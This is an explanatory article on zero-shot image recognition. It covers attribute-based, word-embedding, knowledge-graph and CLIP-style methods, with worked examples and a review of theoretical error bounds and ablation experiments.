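# Zero-shot recognition with semantic embeddings and knowledge graphs, and how far it can be relied on

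## How a recogniser can name a class it was never shown

Zero-shot recognition means assigning an image to a class for which the system had no labelled training images. The system instead has a description of the class, which may be a list of attributes, a vector computed from text, a sentence, or a position in a network of related concepts. In the usual example, someone who knows horses and has heard that a zebra looks like a horse with black and white stripes can recognise a zebra at first sight. Since 2008, computer vision researchers have tried to build image classifiers that do something similar.

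The reason for building such recognisers is mostly practical. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, estimated that the world has tens of thousands of object classes and noted that only a very few of them had collections of labelled images. More labelling does not always solve the problem. Romera-Paredes and Torr (2015), in *An embarrassingly simple approach to zero-shot learning*, give the examples of detecting new species, where the list of classes keeps growing, and shopping for a particular model of dress, where the classes are too fine for anyone to photograph and label them all.

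### Why an ordinary classifier has no answer to give

In an ordinary image classifier, a neural network turns the image into a long list of numbers, called features, and a last layer turns the features into one score for each training class. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A classifier trained on horses, tigers and lorries has only those three outputs, so it must divide all the probability among them even when the photograph shows a zebra. Adding a zebra output does not help by itself, because its weights have to be learned from labelled images of zebras. Wang, Ye and Gupta (2018), in *Zero-shot Recognition via Semantic Embeddings and Knowledge Graphs*, estimate that adding a category requires thousands of training examples and retraining.

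The labels cause a further difficulty. Frome, Corrado and colleagues point out in *DeViSE* that such a classifier treats all its labels as disconnected from one another. "Horse" is output one and "lorry" is output three, but one could shuffle the numbers before training without changing anything that matters, so the numbering does not place a zebra nearer to a horse than to a lorry.

Norouzi, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) state the problem formally in *Zero-Shot Learning by Convex Combination of Semantic Embeddings*. The training images and the test images have labels from two sets that share no members. Without side information about how the labels relate, the task is infeasible. The standard remedy is to give every class *y*, including those with no training images, a vector *s(y)*, called its semantic embedding, so that similar classes have nearby vectors. The system learns from the labelled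 images to map images into this vector space, and it names the class of a new image by looking up which class vector is near.

A seen class, such as horse in the example above, has labelled images in the training set. An unseen class, such as zebra, has none, but its name and description are on the list of possible answers. An unknown class is not on the list. If someone gives a photograph of a teapot to a system that chooses among animals, the only right response is to reject the image.

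Researchers test such systems in two main ways. A conventional zero-shot test allows only unseen classes as answers, so a system shown a zebra cannot wrongly answer "horse" if horse is a seen class. A generalised zero-shot test allows both seen and unseen classes. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, call the generalised setting more realistic. This seems right, because a user would not usually know in advance that every image shows an unseen class. Neither test, in its basic form, includes unknown classes. The usual measure in both is top-*k* accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the system's *k* highest-scoring answers.

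Researchers were working on the idea before it was called zero-shot learning. In *Zero-data Learning of New Tasks*, Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio (2008) worked on written characters and described each one by a drawing of 7 by 5 pixels. This suits characters well, but Akata, Perronnin and colleagues remark in *Label-Embedding for Image Classification* that it is difficult to extend to visual categories in general. A 35-pixel drawing cannot represent a category such as furniture. At the same conference as Larochelle and colleagues, Chang, Ratinov, Roth and Srikumar presented a counterpart for text, which they called dataless classification. A year later, Palatucci, Pomerleau, Hinton and Mitchell (2009) introduced the phrase "zero-shot learning" in *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, as a play on "one-shot learning", which means learning a class from a single example. They analysed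 a recogniser that predicts a list of properties for its input and then picks the class whose list is nearest.

### Predicting attributes first

Lampert and colleagues applied this scheme to animal photographs in the same year. Their method, Direct Attribute Prediction, needs a class-attribute matrix, a table with a row for each class and a column for each attribute. They took theirs from the psychologist Osherson, who had recorded how strongly people associate 85 attributes with 50 kinds of animal, and they collected images of the same 50 kinds. The collection holds 30,475 images, according to *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification*, the dataset's page at the Austrian research institute ISTA.

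Training produces one detector per attribute. The photographs need only class labels, because the table supplies the attribute labels. If the row for horse has a one under "has hooves", every horse photograph serves as a positive example of hooves. This saves a great deal of labour, but it also means that a photograph counts as a positive example even when long grass hides the hooves.

For a new image each detector gives a probability that its attribute is present. The system then goes through the unseen classes and asks how well each row of the table fits. In the form in which Xian and colleagues write the rule, the score of class *c* is a product over all *M* attributes:

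score(*c*) = ∏ₘ p(*aₘ* = value listed for *c* | image) / p(*aₘ* = value listed for *c*)

The recogniser picks the class with the highest score. The denominator is the frequency of that attribute value among the training classes, included because a value that nearly every class shares is weak evidence for any one of them.

Suppose there are three attributes, each present in half of the seen classes, and the detectors give 0.9 for stripes, 0.8 for hooves and 0.1 for paws. The denominators are the same for every class, so they drop out of the comparison. Zebra (stripes, hooves, no paws) scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648. Donkey (no stripes, hooves, no paws) scores 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072, and leopard (no stripes, no hooves, paws) scores 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002. The system picks zebra without having been trained on any zebra photographs. Adding the okapi requires one more row in the table and no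 further training.

Lampert and colleagues also proposed an indirect variant, which Xian and colleagues compare with the direct one. An ordinary classifier first assigns a probability to each seen class. To get the probability of stripes, the method multiplies each class's probability by the table's entry for stripes in that class, then adds the results. If the classifier assigns an image 0.6 for horse and 0.4 for tiger, the probability of stripes is 0.4, because the table lists stripes for tigers but not for horses. The scoring is then the same as in the direct variant.

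Critics soon pointed out that the product rule treats attributes as independent, which they seldom are. Romera-Paredes and Torr give the example of "terrestrial" and "farm", which occur together in animals. If two detectors respond to the same green field, the product counts the field twice. The rule also cannot give less weight to a detector that is usually wrong, so "lives in the forest", which may not be visible at all, counts as much as "has stripes". Akata and colleagues add that each detector is trained to predict its own attribute as well as possible, which may not be the best way to separate the classes.

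Building the attribute table also takes a lot of work. Fu, Xiang and Gong (2014), in *Semantic Graph for Zero-Shot Learning*, observe that birds and trees need very different sets of attributes. Norouzi and colleagues argue that with thousands of classes, someone would have to fill in thousands of attributes for each, and many of the entries would be debatable.

### Using word vectors as the description

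Embedding methods avoid the table by taking the description of a class from ordinary text. A language model called skip-gram is trained on a large body of text to give each term a vector from which it can predict the neighbouring terms. Words that appear in similar contexts therefore get similar vectors. Frome and colleagues trained such a model on 5.4 billion words of Wikipedia, and the nearest neighbours of "tiger shark" were all other sharks or the word "shark" itself, though nobody had listed features such as fins or teeth. The closeness of two vectors reflects how people write about things, and the method has to assume that it also reflects how the things look.

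DeViSE, which Frome and colleagues presented in 2013, learns a direct route from the image to this space. They took a network already trained to classify 1,000 kinds of object, removed its softmax layer, and put in its place a matrix *M* that turns the network's 4,096 image features into a vector with as many entries as the word vectors have (500 or 1,000). Training adjusts *M* so that the image's vector lies closer to the word for the right label than to the words for wrong ones. With *v* for the features and *t* for a word vector, the loss on one image is

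loss = Σ max[0, 0.1 − *t*(right)·*Mv* + *t*(wrong)·*Mv*]

where the sum runs over wrong labels. If the right word scores 0.70 and a wrong one 0.65, that pair adds 0.05 to the loss; a wrong word at 0.40 adds nothing, since the right one already leads by more than the margin of 0.1. Once *M* has settled, the training goes on into the lower layers of the network and adjusts the image features as well.

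Earlier work had instead minimised the squared distance between the image's vector and the right word's vector. Frome and colleagues preferred a ranking because only the nearest word matters at test time, and a wrong word can be nearer than the right one even when the squared distance to the right one is small. To name a new image, the system computes *Mv* and looks for the closest word vectors, including those of words that never labelled a training image. Frome and colleagues give the example of an oceanic shark whose species is absent from the training images. The system has a fair chance of choosing that species over "nuclear submarine", because the species' name lies among the names of sharks it has images for, while "nuclear submarine" lies among other vessels.

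ConSE, the method of Norouzi and colleagues, reaches the same space without training anything further. It leaves the ordinary classifier as it is, takes the *T* seen classes with the highest probabilities, and averages their word vectors with the probabilities as weights:

*f*(image) = (1/*Z*) Σₜ p(class *t* | image) · *s*(class *t*)

*Z* is the sum of the *T* probabilities. The answer is the candidate whose vector has the largest cosine with *f*, meaning it points most nearly in the same direction. The name stands for "convex combination of semantic embeddings", where a convex combination is a weighted average with no negative weights. *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a textbook, identifies the method's underlying assumption that a new category can be made by combining seen ones. Norouzi and colleagues illustrate this with the liger, a cross between a lion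 and a tiger, whose word vector probably lies about halfway between those of its parents.

An example with invented numbers shows how the method works. The seen classes are horse, tiger and lorry, with word vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The unseen candidates are zebra at (0.8, 0.6) and leopard at (0.28, 0.96). All five vectors have length one. For a photograph of a zebra, the classifier gives horse 0.6, tiger 0.3 and lorry 0.1. With *T* = 3 the probabilities add up to one, so *Z* = 1. The first coordinate of the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−0.6) = 0.54, and the second is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.8) = 0.22. The average has length 0.583, so its cosine with zebra is (0.54 × 0.8 + 0.22 × 0.6) / 0.583 = 0.97. Its cosine with leopard is 0.62, so the system labels the photograph "zebra".

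The table repeats the calculation for two further zebra photographs, on which the classifier's output is different.

| Probabilities for horse, tiger, lorry | Average vector | Cosine with zebra | Cosine with leopard | Cosine with horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | (0.54, 0.22) | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | (0.24, 0.52) | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | (0.82, 0.06) | 0.84 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

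In the middle row the stripes have pushed the probability towards tiger, which moves the average into the part of the space where the big cats are. The recogniser picks leopard, although leopards have no stripes, because the word vectors here encode roughly "kind of animal" and not stripes. The bottom row counts as a success in a conventional test, where horse is not a permitted answer and zebra scores far higher than leopard. In a generalised test the same image counts as an error, since horse is also a permitted answer and fits almost perfectly. This error is built into the method. When the classifier puts nearly all its probability on one seen class, the average is nearly that class's own vector. The recogniser would also label a teapot as zebra or leopard, because it always picks the class with the larger cosine.

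It is less clear whether leaving out the learned mapping makes ConSE more robust. Fu and colleagues think it does, because a mapping fitted to seen classes may not suit unseen ones, a problem called domain shift, and ConSE avoids this by comparing classes only through their word vectors. But the classifier inside ConSE also learned from seen classes, and it has to produce probabilities for zebra images without having been trained on any. Xian and colleagues accordingly list ConSE among the two-stage methods, which they think suffer from a mismatch between the intermediate task (here, recognising seen classes) and the target task.

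### Scoring an image against a description

Romera-Paredes and Torr return to attributes but drop the separate detectors. Their method, ESZSL (for "embarrassingly simple zero-shot learning"), has a single learned matrix *W* and scores an image with features *x* against a class with description *y* as

score = *x*′*Wy*

The prime turns the column of features into a row, so that the product is one number. For each pair of an image feature and an attribute, the system multiplies the feature's value, the attribute's value for the class, and the corresponding entry of *W*, which measures how strongly the feature counts as evidence for the attribute. The score is the sum of these products. The system computes this score for every candidate class and chooses the highest-scoring one.

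*W* is trained on images from seen classes to predict the class, using the attributes only as a means to that end. An attribute that does little to separate the classes can therefore end up with little weight, which the product rule of Direct Attribute Prediction does not allow. The class descriptions stay fixed during training. At test time, descriptions of the new classes replace them, and *W* stays the same.

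The "simple" in the title refers to the way one finds *W*. Let *X* hold the features of all training images, *S* the descriptions of the seen classes, and *Y* a +1 for each image's own class and a −1 for every other. Romera-Paredes and Torr minimise the squared difference between the scores and *Y*, plus penalties that keep the projected images and descriptions from growing large. One of these penalties has weight γ, another has weight λ, and a third, on the size of *W* itself, has a weight equal to their product. The best matrix then has an exact formula:

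*W* = (*XX*′ + γ*I*)⁻¹ *XYS*′ (*SS*′ + λ*I*)⁻¹

where *I* is the identity matrix. It fits on one line of code and needs no step-by-step optimisation.

Xian and colleagues use the form *x*′*Wy* as a common notation for several methods, including DeViSE, where *y* is a word vector and the learned matrix *W* corresponds to *M*. The methods differ mainly in the loss they minimise in training. Akata and colleagues, whose own method has the same form, stress that *y* can be any description written as a vector, such as attributes, a position in a hierarchy or a summary of a text. Researchers can therefore compare sources of description while keeping the rest of the system the same. Because the score depends on the class only through *y*, two classes with identical descriptions get identical scores on every image, even if the classes look different.

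### Graphs and phrases in place of single vectors

A word vector places a class near its relatives without recording how they are related. A knowledge graph records this in its edges, which join concepts by relations such as "is a kind of". One example is WordNet, the hierarchy of English concepts from which the ImageNet collection of images takes its classes. With such a graph, a recogniser can use what it learned about giraffes to identify an okapi, even if the word "okapi" is too rare in ordinary text to have a good vector. Fu and colleagues used a simple graph that joins each class to the classes with the most similar word vectors. Their system attaches a test image to the seen classes it most resembles, starts a random walk from there, and picks the unseen class where the walk is most likely to end. Because the walk can pass through other seen classes, the system can pick an unseen class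 that has no direct link to the ones the image resembles. Wang and colleagues instead feed the word vectors of all classes into a graph convolutional network, which repeatedly mixes each node's vector with those of its neighbours, and train it to produce classifier weights for each node. These weights can be checked against the ones learned from images for seen classes, and they supply the missing last-layer output for unseen classes.

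A vision-language model replaces the word vector with an encoded phrase. The best-known early example is OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It has an image network and a text network, trained together on pictures paired with text from the web, that produce vectors in the same space. The user writes a phrase for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a zebra" and "a photo of a leopard". The text network encodes the phrases, the image network encodes the picture, and the phrase with the largest cosine gives the answer, as in DeViSE. A phrase can identify a class more precisely than word vectors can. "Crane" has one skip-gram vector for both the bird and the machine, and Wang and colleagues average the vectors of the words in a longer name, which places "sea lion" between "sea" and "lion".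 A phrase encoder processes the words together and in order, and the user can add "a large wading bird" to specify which crane is meant. However, it is less clear which classes count as unseen. With DeViSE one can check the 1,000 training labels to confirm that a class is missing, whereas a model trained on web captions may have been trained on many pictures of zebras captioned with the word "zebra".

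## What theory can guarantee from class descriptions alone

A zero-shot recogniser can fail in two ways. It may misread an image of an unseen class because of domain shift, or it may read the image correctly but be unable to identify the class because more than one description fits. If an attribute table lists stripes, hooves and no paws for both the zebra and the okapi, even a recogniser with perfect attribute detectors has to guess between them. *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes* (Mazzetto, Menghini and colleagues, 2022) divides the error of attribute-based methods into these two parts and calculates the part caused by ambiguous descriptions. Domain shift is a harder problem, and without strong assumptions there is no limit on the error it can cause.

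### Why domain shift has no general bound

If the tiger is the only seen class with stripes and also the only one with orange and black fur, a stripe detector and a detector for orange and black fur will agree on every training image. The training data therefore provides no basis for choosing between them, even though they disagree on every zebra.

The argument generalises to any two possible worlds in which the seen classes look exactly the same but the right answers for the unseen classes are opposite. A learner with data only on seen classes produces the same detector in both worlds, so whatever it gets right in one it gets wrong in the other. Its error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives a formal result of this kind under the name "support mismatch impossibility".

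To do better, one has to assume something about how the old and new data relate. The usual framework is domain adaptation, the study of predictors that learn on data from one source and then work on data from another. The same text sets out a well-known bound by Ben-David and collaborators:

error on new data ≤ error on old data + discrepancy + joint error

The discrepancy is large when a classifier can easily tell the two sets of data apart. The joint error is the error of the single predictor that does best on both sets together. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) notes that there is no guarantee for the new data if the joint error is too large. Mazzetto and colleagues point out that nobody can check the joint error in zero-shot recognition, because that would take labelled images of the unseen classes. They add that the discrepancy can be computed in principle,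 but that researchers have managed it only in very specific cases.

Assuming only some of these conditions is not enough. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) collects impossibility theorems on this point. Even if each image's correct label is the same in both sets and only the mix of images changes, a small joint error does not guarantee success. Having a small discrepancy instead does not guarantee it either, and the learner's error can then exceed one half with high probability.

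### What the early guarantees assumed

The first formal guarantee came from Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, in *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*. In their analysis every class has one fixed list of *p* yes-or-no features. A separate linear classifier predicts each feature, and the recogniser picks the class whose list differs from the prediction in the fewest places. A class with no close neighbours can tolerate several wrong features, while a class whose list nearly matches another's can tolerate hardly any. If τ is the number of mistakes that a prediction can tolerate, the probability of naming an unseen class correctly is

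(1 − δ)ᵖ × B × (1 − γ)

Here δ is the chance that training fails to produce a good enough classifier for a given feature, and γ is the accepted chance that some other class lies nearer than the right one. *B* is the probability of making at most τ mistakes when each of the *p* features is wrong with probability τ/*p*.

With ten features, one tolerated mistake, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, the three factors are 0.904, 0.736 and 0.95, and their product is 0.63. Even this modest guarantee requires roughly 200,000 labelled examples or more, by the accompanying formula, if each input consists of 500 numbers. Palatucci and colleagues had 58 brain scans per person in their case study, which predicted the word a person was thinking of. Their system used 218 features taken from people's answers to questions about each word, and it chose correctly between two words absent from training 80.9% of the time,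 averaged over nine people. The guarantee's conditions are therefore sufficient for success but far from necessary. The case study also fell outside those conditions because it used graded features and a different measure of distance.

The most important assumption behind guarantees of this type, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds, is that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. Mazzetto and colleagues point out that the analysis treats the training classes as a random sample from a distribution of classes, whereas in practice someone fixes the seen and unseen classes beforehand. They also object that attributes are not independent, and that members of a class do not all have the same attributes.

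Romera-Paredes and Torr derived an error bound for ESZSL, their method with a single learned matrix, by treating zero-shot recognition as domain adaptation. They combine each image with a class description into one long vector and classify whether the two match. The distribution of these pairs changes at test time because the descriptions are different, even if the distribution of images stays the same. If the test descriptions are the same as the training descriptions, the discrepancy is zero, and the bound reduces to the standard one for an ordinary classifier, provided some linear classifier fits perfectly. If every unseen description is orthogonal to every seen one, the bound exceeds one and gives no guarantee. For attribute values between 0 and 1, this happens when the seen and unseen classes have no attributes in common, such as when a model is trained on animals described by fur and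 tails and tested on vehicles described by wheels and windows.

Romera-Paredes and Torr conclude that no transfer is possible in the orthogonal case. Mazzetto and colleagues restate the result more strongly, as an error that can be arbitrarily large in the worst case. An upper bound above one does not by itself prove that a recogniser fails, but the formula for the ESZSL matrix *W* settles the matter for that method. One can rewrite the evidence for an unseen description *y* as

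*Wy* = (*XX*′ + γ*I*)⁻¹ *XY* (*S*′*S* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *S*′*y*

where γ and λ are now the two penalty weights of ESZSL. The last factor, *S*′*y*, lists the overlap of *y* with each seen description. If all these overlaps are zero, then *Wy* is zero, every unseen class gets a score of zero on every image, and the method can only guess. Real cases lie between the two extremes. How the discrepancy depends on the two sets of descriptions is a question that Romera-Paredes and Torr left open.

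### The best error that a table of attributes can guarantee

Mazzetto and colleagues set domain shift aside. They assume perfect attribute detectors and ask how accurately any method could identify an image's class from the detected attributes and the class-attribute matrix *A*. The entry *Aⱼᵢ* is the probability that a member of class *j* shows attribute *i*. There are *k* classes, all equally common.

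The matrix gives the frequency of each attribute in each class but not which attributes occur together, and that can determine whether the classes can be told apart. In their example there are two classes and two attributes, and every entry of the matrix is ½. At least two situations fit this matrix. In the first, members of one class always have both attributes or neither, while members of the other always have exactly one, so counting the attributes identifies every image correctly. In the second, images of both classes have both attributes half the time and neither the other half, so the attributes carry no information about the class and any rule is wrong half the time.

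To treat this in general, let *v* stand for a complete list of which attributes are present and absent, and let *p*(*v*, *j*) be the share of images that have the list *v* and belong to class *j*. The set 𝒫(*A*) contains every such distribution that agrees with the matrix and gives all classes equal shares. For a known *p*, the best possible rule names the most common class for each list, and its error is

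Q(*p*) = 1 − Σᵥ maxⱼ *p*(*v*, *j*)

The worst-case error Q is the largest value of Q(*p*) over all distributions in 𝒫(*A*).

A recogniser can have an error below Q on real images, because the actual distribution may be much easier than the worst one. But someone who has only the matrix cannot exclude the worst distribution, and so cannot guarantee an error below Q. Mazzetto and colleagues use von Neumann's minimax theorem from game theory to prove that the bound is also tight, meaning that some rule has an expected error of at most Q on every distribution in the set. For some lists, the rule may have to choose among the classes at random, with fixed probabilities.

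A linear program, which is a standard type of optimisation problem, gives the value of Q. The unknowns are the shares *q*(*v*, *j*) and, for each list, a number *mᵥ* that stands for the largest share in that list:

minimise Σᵥ *mᵥ*, subject to

- Σ *q*(*v*, *j*) over all lists containing attribute *i* = *Aⱼᵢ*/*k*, for every class and attribute
- Σᵥ *q*(*v*, *j*) = 1/*k*, for every class
- *mᵥ* ≥ *q*(*v*, *j*) ≥ 0, for every list and class

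The sum of the *mᵥ* is the accuracy of the best rule, so its minimum is 1 − Q. This minimum gets harder to compute as attributes are added, because each one doubles the number of lists. Fifteen attributes and ten classes give 327,680 shares to solve for, which a computer can manage. The 85 attributes of the animal dataset would give about 4 × 10²⁵ lists.

With two classes there is a short formula. If attribute *i* has probability αᵢ in one class and βᵢ in the other, then

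Q = ½ (1 − maxᵢ |βᵢ − αᵢ|)

Q depends only on the attribute with the largest gap. If 95% of zebras and 5% of donkeys show stripes in a photograph, the gap is 0.9 and Q is 0.05. A rule that uses only stripes achieves this error regardless of the other attributes.

Suppose 70% of bird species A and 30% of species B have a red crown, while 60% of A and 40% of B have barred wings. The largest gap is 0.4, so Q is 0.3. The table shows a distribution that matches all four percentages, but in which checking the wings as well as the crown doesn't help tell the species apart.

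| Attributes present | Share of species A | Share of species B | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crown and barred wings | 0.6 | 0.3 | A |
| Red crown only | 0.1 | 0.0 | A |
| Barred wings only | 0.0 | 0.1 | B |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.6 | B |

The best rule is to answer A when the crown is red and B otherwise, regardless of bars. This rule misclassifies 30% of each species. Mazzetto and colleagues prove that one can always construct such a distribution, so Q stays at 0.3 no matter how many weaker attributes are added.

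Several weak clues can add up to a strong one if they are independent. With eleven independent attributes, each present in 70% of A and 30% of B, a majority vote is wrong only about 8% of the time. If the eleven attributes always occur together, however, they amount to one attribute and the error is 30%. The matrix is the same in both cases, so it does not determine the error rate. The product rule of Direct Attribute Prediction in effect assumes that the attributes are independent.

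For more than two classes, Mazzetto and colleagues offer an estimate that needs less computation and uses the two-class formula. They divide the classes into pairs, add up the pairs' bounds, and multiply the sum by 2/*k*. With four classes in two pairs whose bounds are 0.3 and 0.1, Q must be at least 0.2. They choose the pairing that makes this estimate as large as possible.

### How real recognisers compare with the bound

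Mazzetto and colleagues tested several attribute-based methods, including Direct Attribute Prediction and ESZSL, on four standard datasets. Because the linear program grows so fast, they used at most 15 attributes at a time. They added these one by one, each time choosing the attribute that lowered the bound most. They also used only random subsets of the classes in the bird and scene datasets.

Actual errors were often well above the bound. Mazzetto and colleagues say that most of this gap comes from domain shift. This is plausible, but the comparison does not measure domain shift separately. On birds and scenes, the errors roughly followed the bound as the number of attributes grew. The bound may therefore help in choosing which attributes to add, even where it estimates the error poorly.

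They then removed domain shift by using artificial data. They drew attribute lists from the worst-case distribution found by the linear program, gave these lists directly to the methods as features, and used the same distribution and classes for training and testing. The errors fell close to the bound, and no method went below it. This confirms the mathematics, but it does not show that real attributes are ever correlated so unhelpfully.

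The two-class formula also gives a bound for every pair of classes, and computing it requires no test images. To see whether these bounds predict which classes a method confuses, Mazzetto and colleagues calculated a "skewness" score. It compares the average bound of the pairs that the method confused with the average expected if errors fell on pairs at random. A score above one means that the errors concentrate on the pairs that should be hard according to the formula. The table gives the range of scores across six methods and the accuracy of the best method when it had all the attributes.

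| Dataset | Images | Seen and unseen classes | Attributes | Best accuracy | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aPascal-aYahoo (animals and vehicles) | 15,339 | 20 and 12 | 64 | 38.6% | 1.20 to 5.09 |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 37,322 | 40 and 10 | 85 | 69.2% | 3.07 to 3.56 |
| Caltech-UCSD Birds | 11,788 | 150 and 50 | 312 | 57.2% | 2.96 to 3.87 |
| SUN (scenes) | 14,340 | 645 and 72 | 102 | 61.7% | 3.09 to 3.59 |

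All 24 scores are above one. The lowest is for a method that classified only 16.5% of images correctly, so many of its errors probably had other causes. The pairwise bounds are therefore useful for predicting which classes a recogniser will mix up. The theory may not be needed for this, though, because a simpler measure, such as the distance between two rows of the matrix, might predict the confusions equally well.

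The bound's largest assumption is that the detectors are perfect, but it also requires the matrix to be exact. For three of the four datasets, Mazzetto and colleagues computed the matrix by averaging the attribute annotations of each class's images, including images of the unseen classes. Someone with a new class would have no such images and would have to rely on an expert's estimates. For the animal dataset, they rescaled ratings of how strongly an attribute goes with a class and treated the results as probabilities, which they may not be. The bound also depends on class frequencies, because if some classes may be much more common than others, the worst case can concentrate on the few that are hardest to separate. The method extends to the generalised test if one adds the seen classes to the matrix, but it does not cover word vectors, knowledge graphs or phrases.

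### Guarantees for vision-language models

Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, provide a theory for models of the CLIP type. They compare two ideal predictors. The direct one has learned the relation between images and labels from unlimited labelled data. The indirect one goes from image to caption, using what pretraining revealed about captions, and then from caption to label, using the prompts that the user wrote for each class. Up to a constant factor, the squared gap between the two is at most

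residual dependence + prompt bias

Residual dependence measures how much information about the label the image contains beyond what is in the caption. If the task is to name the species and the caption is "a bird on a branch", most of the useful information is only in the image, so this term is large. Prompt bias measures how far the user's prompts depart from the real relation between captions and labels. A third term, estimation error, comes from using a finite number of training pairs and prompts.

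The first two terms correspond loosely to the ambiguous descriptions of attribute-based methods. Mehta and Harchaoui address domain shift through their assumptions. They assume that the captions which might accompany a given image follow the same distribution in the new task as in pretraining. To apply the estimation error to new images, they either limit how much more common any kind of image can be in the task than in pretraining, or add a term for the mismatch. If the limit is 1,000 times as common, the bound on this error can be 1,000 times as large. They also derive how fast the estimation error shrinks as training pairs are added. In one version, four times as many pairs reduce the corresponding part of the error by a factor of between two and four. These rates hold for kernel methods, an older and mathematically simpler family, but not for the neural networks inside CLIP.

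The result also bounds only the gap between the zero-shot predictor and a directly trained one. If the images do not contain enough information to identify the class, both predictors do badly and the gap can still be zero. The theory concerns tasks without labelled data, which is a weaker condition than requiring the classes to be absent from pretraining.

In a simulation, Mehta and Harchaoui varied the residual dependence while keeping the relation between image and label constant. As the dependence fell towards zero, models trained with the CLIP objective approached the accuracy of the direct predictor. To study prompt bias, they used ImageNet photographs with their original captions. Real captions from held-out images of a class made better prompts than 18 standard templates once there were about ten per class, and in one test of 50 classes they raised accuracy by almost 15 percentage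 points. This is good evidence that prompt bias matters, but the remedy needs captioned images already sorted by class, which a user with a new class does not have. Prompts written by a language model raised top-5 accuracy on textures by nearly 20 percentage points, but on flowers a single standard template often did better.

Other recent guarantees assume more about the prompts. According to Mehta and Harchaoui, a 2025 analysis by Oko and colleagues assumes that residual dependence and prompt bias are both zero, and an earlier bound by Chen and colleagues may stay above zero even when training is perfect and the data do not change. *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) follows the framework of Oko and colleagues. It bounds the zero-shot error by the excess risk of pretraining, which is how much worse the model does on its training objective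 than the best possible model. The analysis assumes ideal prompts, because it scores each class by averaging over texts drawn from that class's own distribution. The zero-shot error is also averaged over all images, so it can be small even if the model makes large errors on a rare class, such as one that supplies one image in 100,000.

Some limits also come from CLIP's cosine scoring rule, so better prompts and more data cannot remove them. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) proves that no shared space with this rule can accurately represent both where objects are ("to the left") and how they relate to each other ("left of") while meeting the paper's basic conditions for representing concepts. The proof takes two objects, two opposite relations and two location terms, and derives a contradiction among the cosines that three images and four phrases would need. The result does not show how often a trained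 model will err, but it suggests that cosine scores may not reliably separate classes whose descriptions differ only in how the same parts are arranged, such as a bird with a white bar above a black one and a bird with the reverse.

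## What controlled experiments with knowledge graphs show

The bounds for attribute tables do not extend to knowledge graphs, so the case for using a graph rests on experiments. The most informative ones are ablations, in which researchers change one part of a recogniser, such as the graph or the number of layers, retrain it and measure how much the accuracy changes. An ablation shows how much that part matters in that system only if nothing else changed at the same time, and in several of the best-known comparisons something else did.

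### Predicting a classifier for every node

In the last layer of an image classifier, each class has its own list of weights for the image's features. Wang and colleagues predict these weights for classes that have no images. For each seen class, they have a word vector and the weights that an ordinary network learned from labelled images, so they could in principle train a second network to predict the weights from the word vector. But each seen class supplies only one training example, and with so few examples, many mappings would fit the seen classes and fail on the rest. The knowledge graph narrows the choice of mappings because linked classes have to share information.

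The tool for this is the graph convolutional network, which Kipf and Welling had introduced for sorting nodes into categories, such as deciding that "dog" and "cat" are mammals. Wang and colleagues changed its output from a category to a list of classifier weights. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Make a node for every class, seen or unseen, join related classes by two-way links, and place each class's word vector at its node. The vectors have 300 numbers and come from GloVe, a word-vector model trained on Wikipedia.
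2. Send the vectors through six layers. Each layer mixes every node's vector with those of its neighbours and multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights.
3. Compare the final vector of each seen class with the classifier that the ordinary network learned from images, and adjust the matrices to reduce the squared difference.
4. To name a new image, compute its features with the ordinary network, multiply them by the predicted classifier of every candidate class, and choose the class with the highest score.

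The rule for one layer is

*Z* = *ÂXW*

where *X* has one row for each node and *Â* is the table of links, scaled so that multiplying by it takes a kind of average over each node and its neighbours. *W* holds the learned weights, which are the same for all nodes. After each layer an activation function multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 and leaves positive ones alone. The vectors have 2,048 numbers after the first two layers, 1,024 after the next two and 512 after the fifth. The sixth layer produces as many numbers as there are image features, because its output has to serve as a classifier on those features.

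The loss is the squared difference between the predicted classifier *ŵᵢ* and the classifier *wᵢ* learned from images, averaged over the seen classes. Wang and colleagues scale all classifiers to length one so that no class gets high scores merely because its weights are large.

A chain of three nodes shows what a layer does. "Horse" is linked to its parent concept "equine", which is linked to "zebra", and only horse has labelled images. To keep the arithmetic short, each vector has two numbers, each node takes a plain average of its own vector and its neighbours', and *W* turns a vector (*a*, *b*) into (2*a*, *b* − *a*).

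| Node | Word vector | After averaging | After multiplying by *W* | After activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | (1, 0) | (0.75, 0.25) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.1) |
| Equine | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Zebra | (0, 1) | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Suppose that this is the last layer and that the classifier learned from horse photographs is (1.4, 0.1). The squared difference is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, and training changes *W* to reduce it. The zebra classifier has no target, but it also changes because it depends on the same *W*. For an image with features (0.3, 0.9), zebra scores 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.60 and horse scores 0.3 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36, so the recogniser picks zebra.

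After this one layer, zebra's vector contains no information from horse's, because horse is two links away. A second layer would bring that information in through equine, and with six layers information can travel six links.

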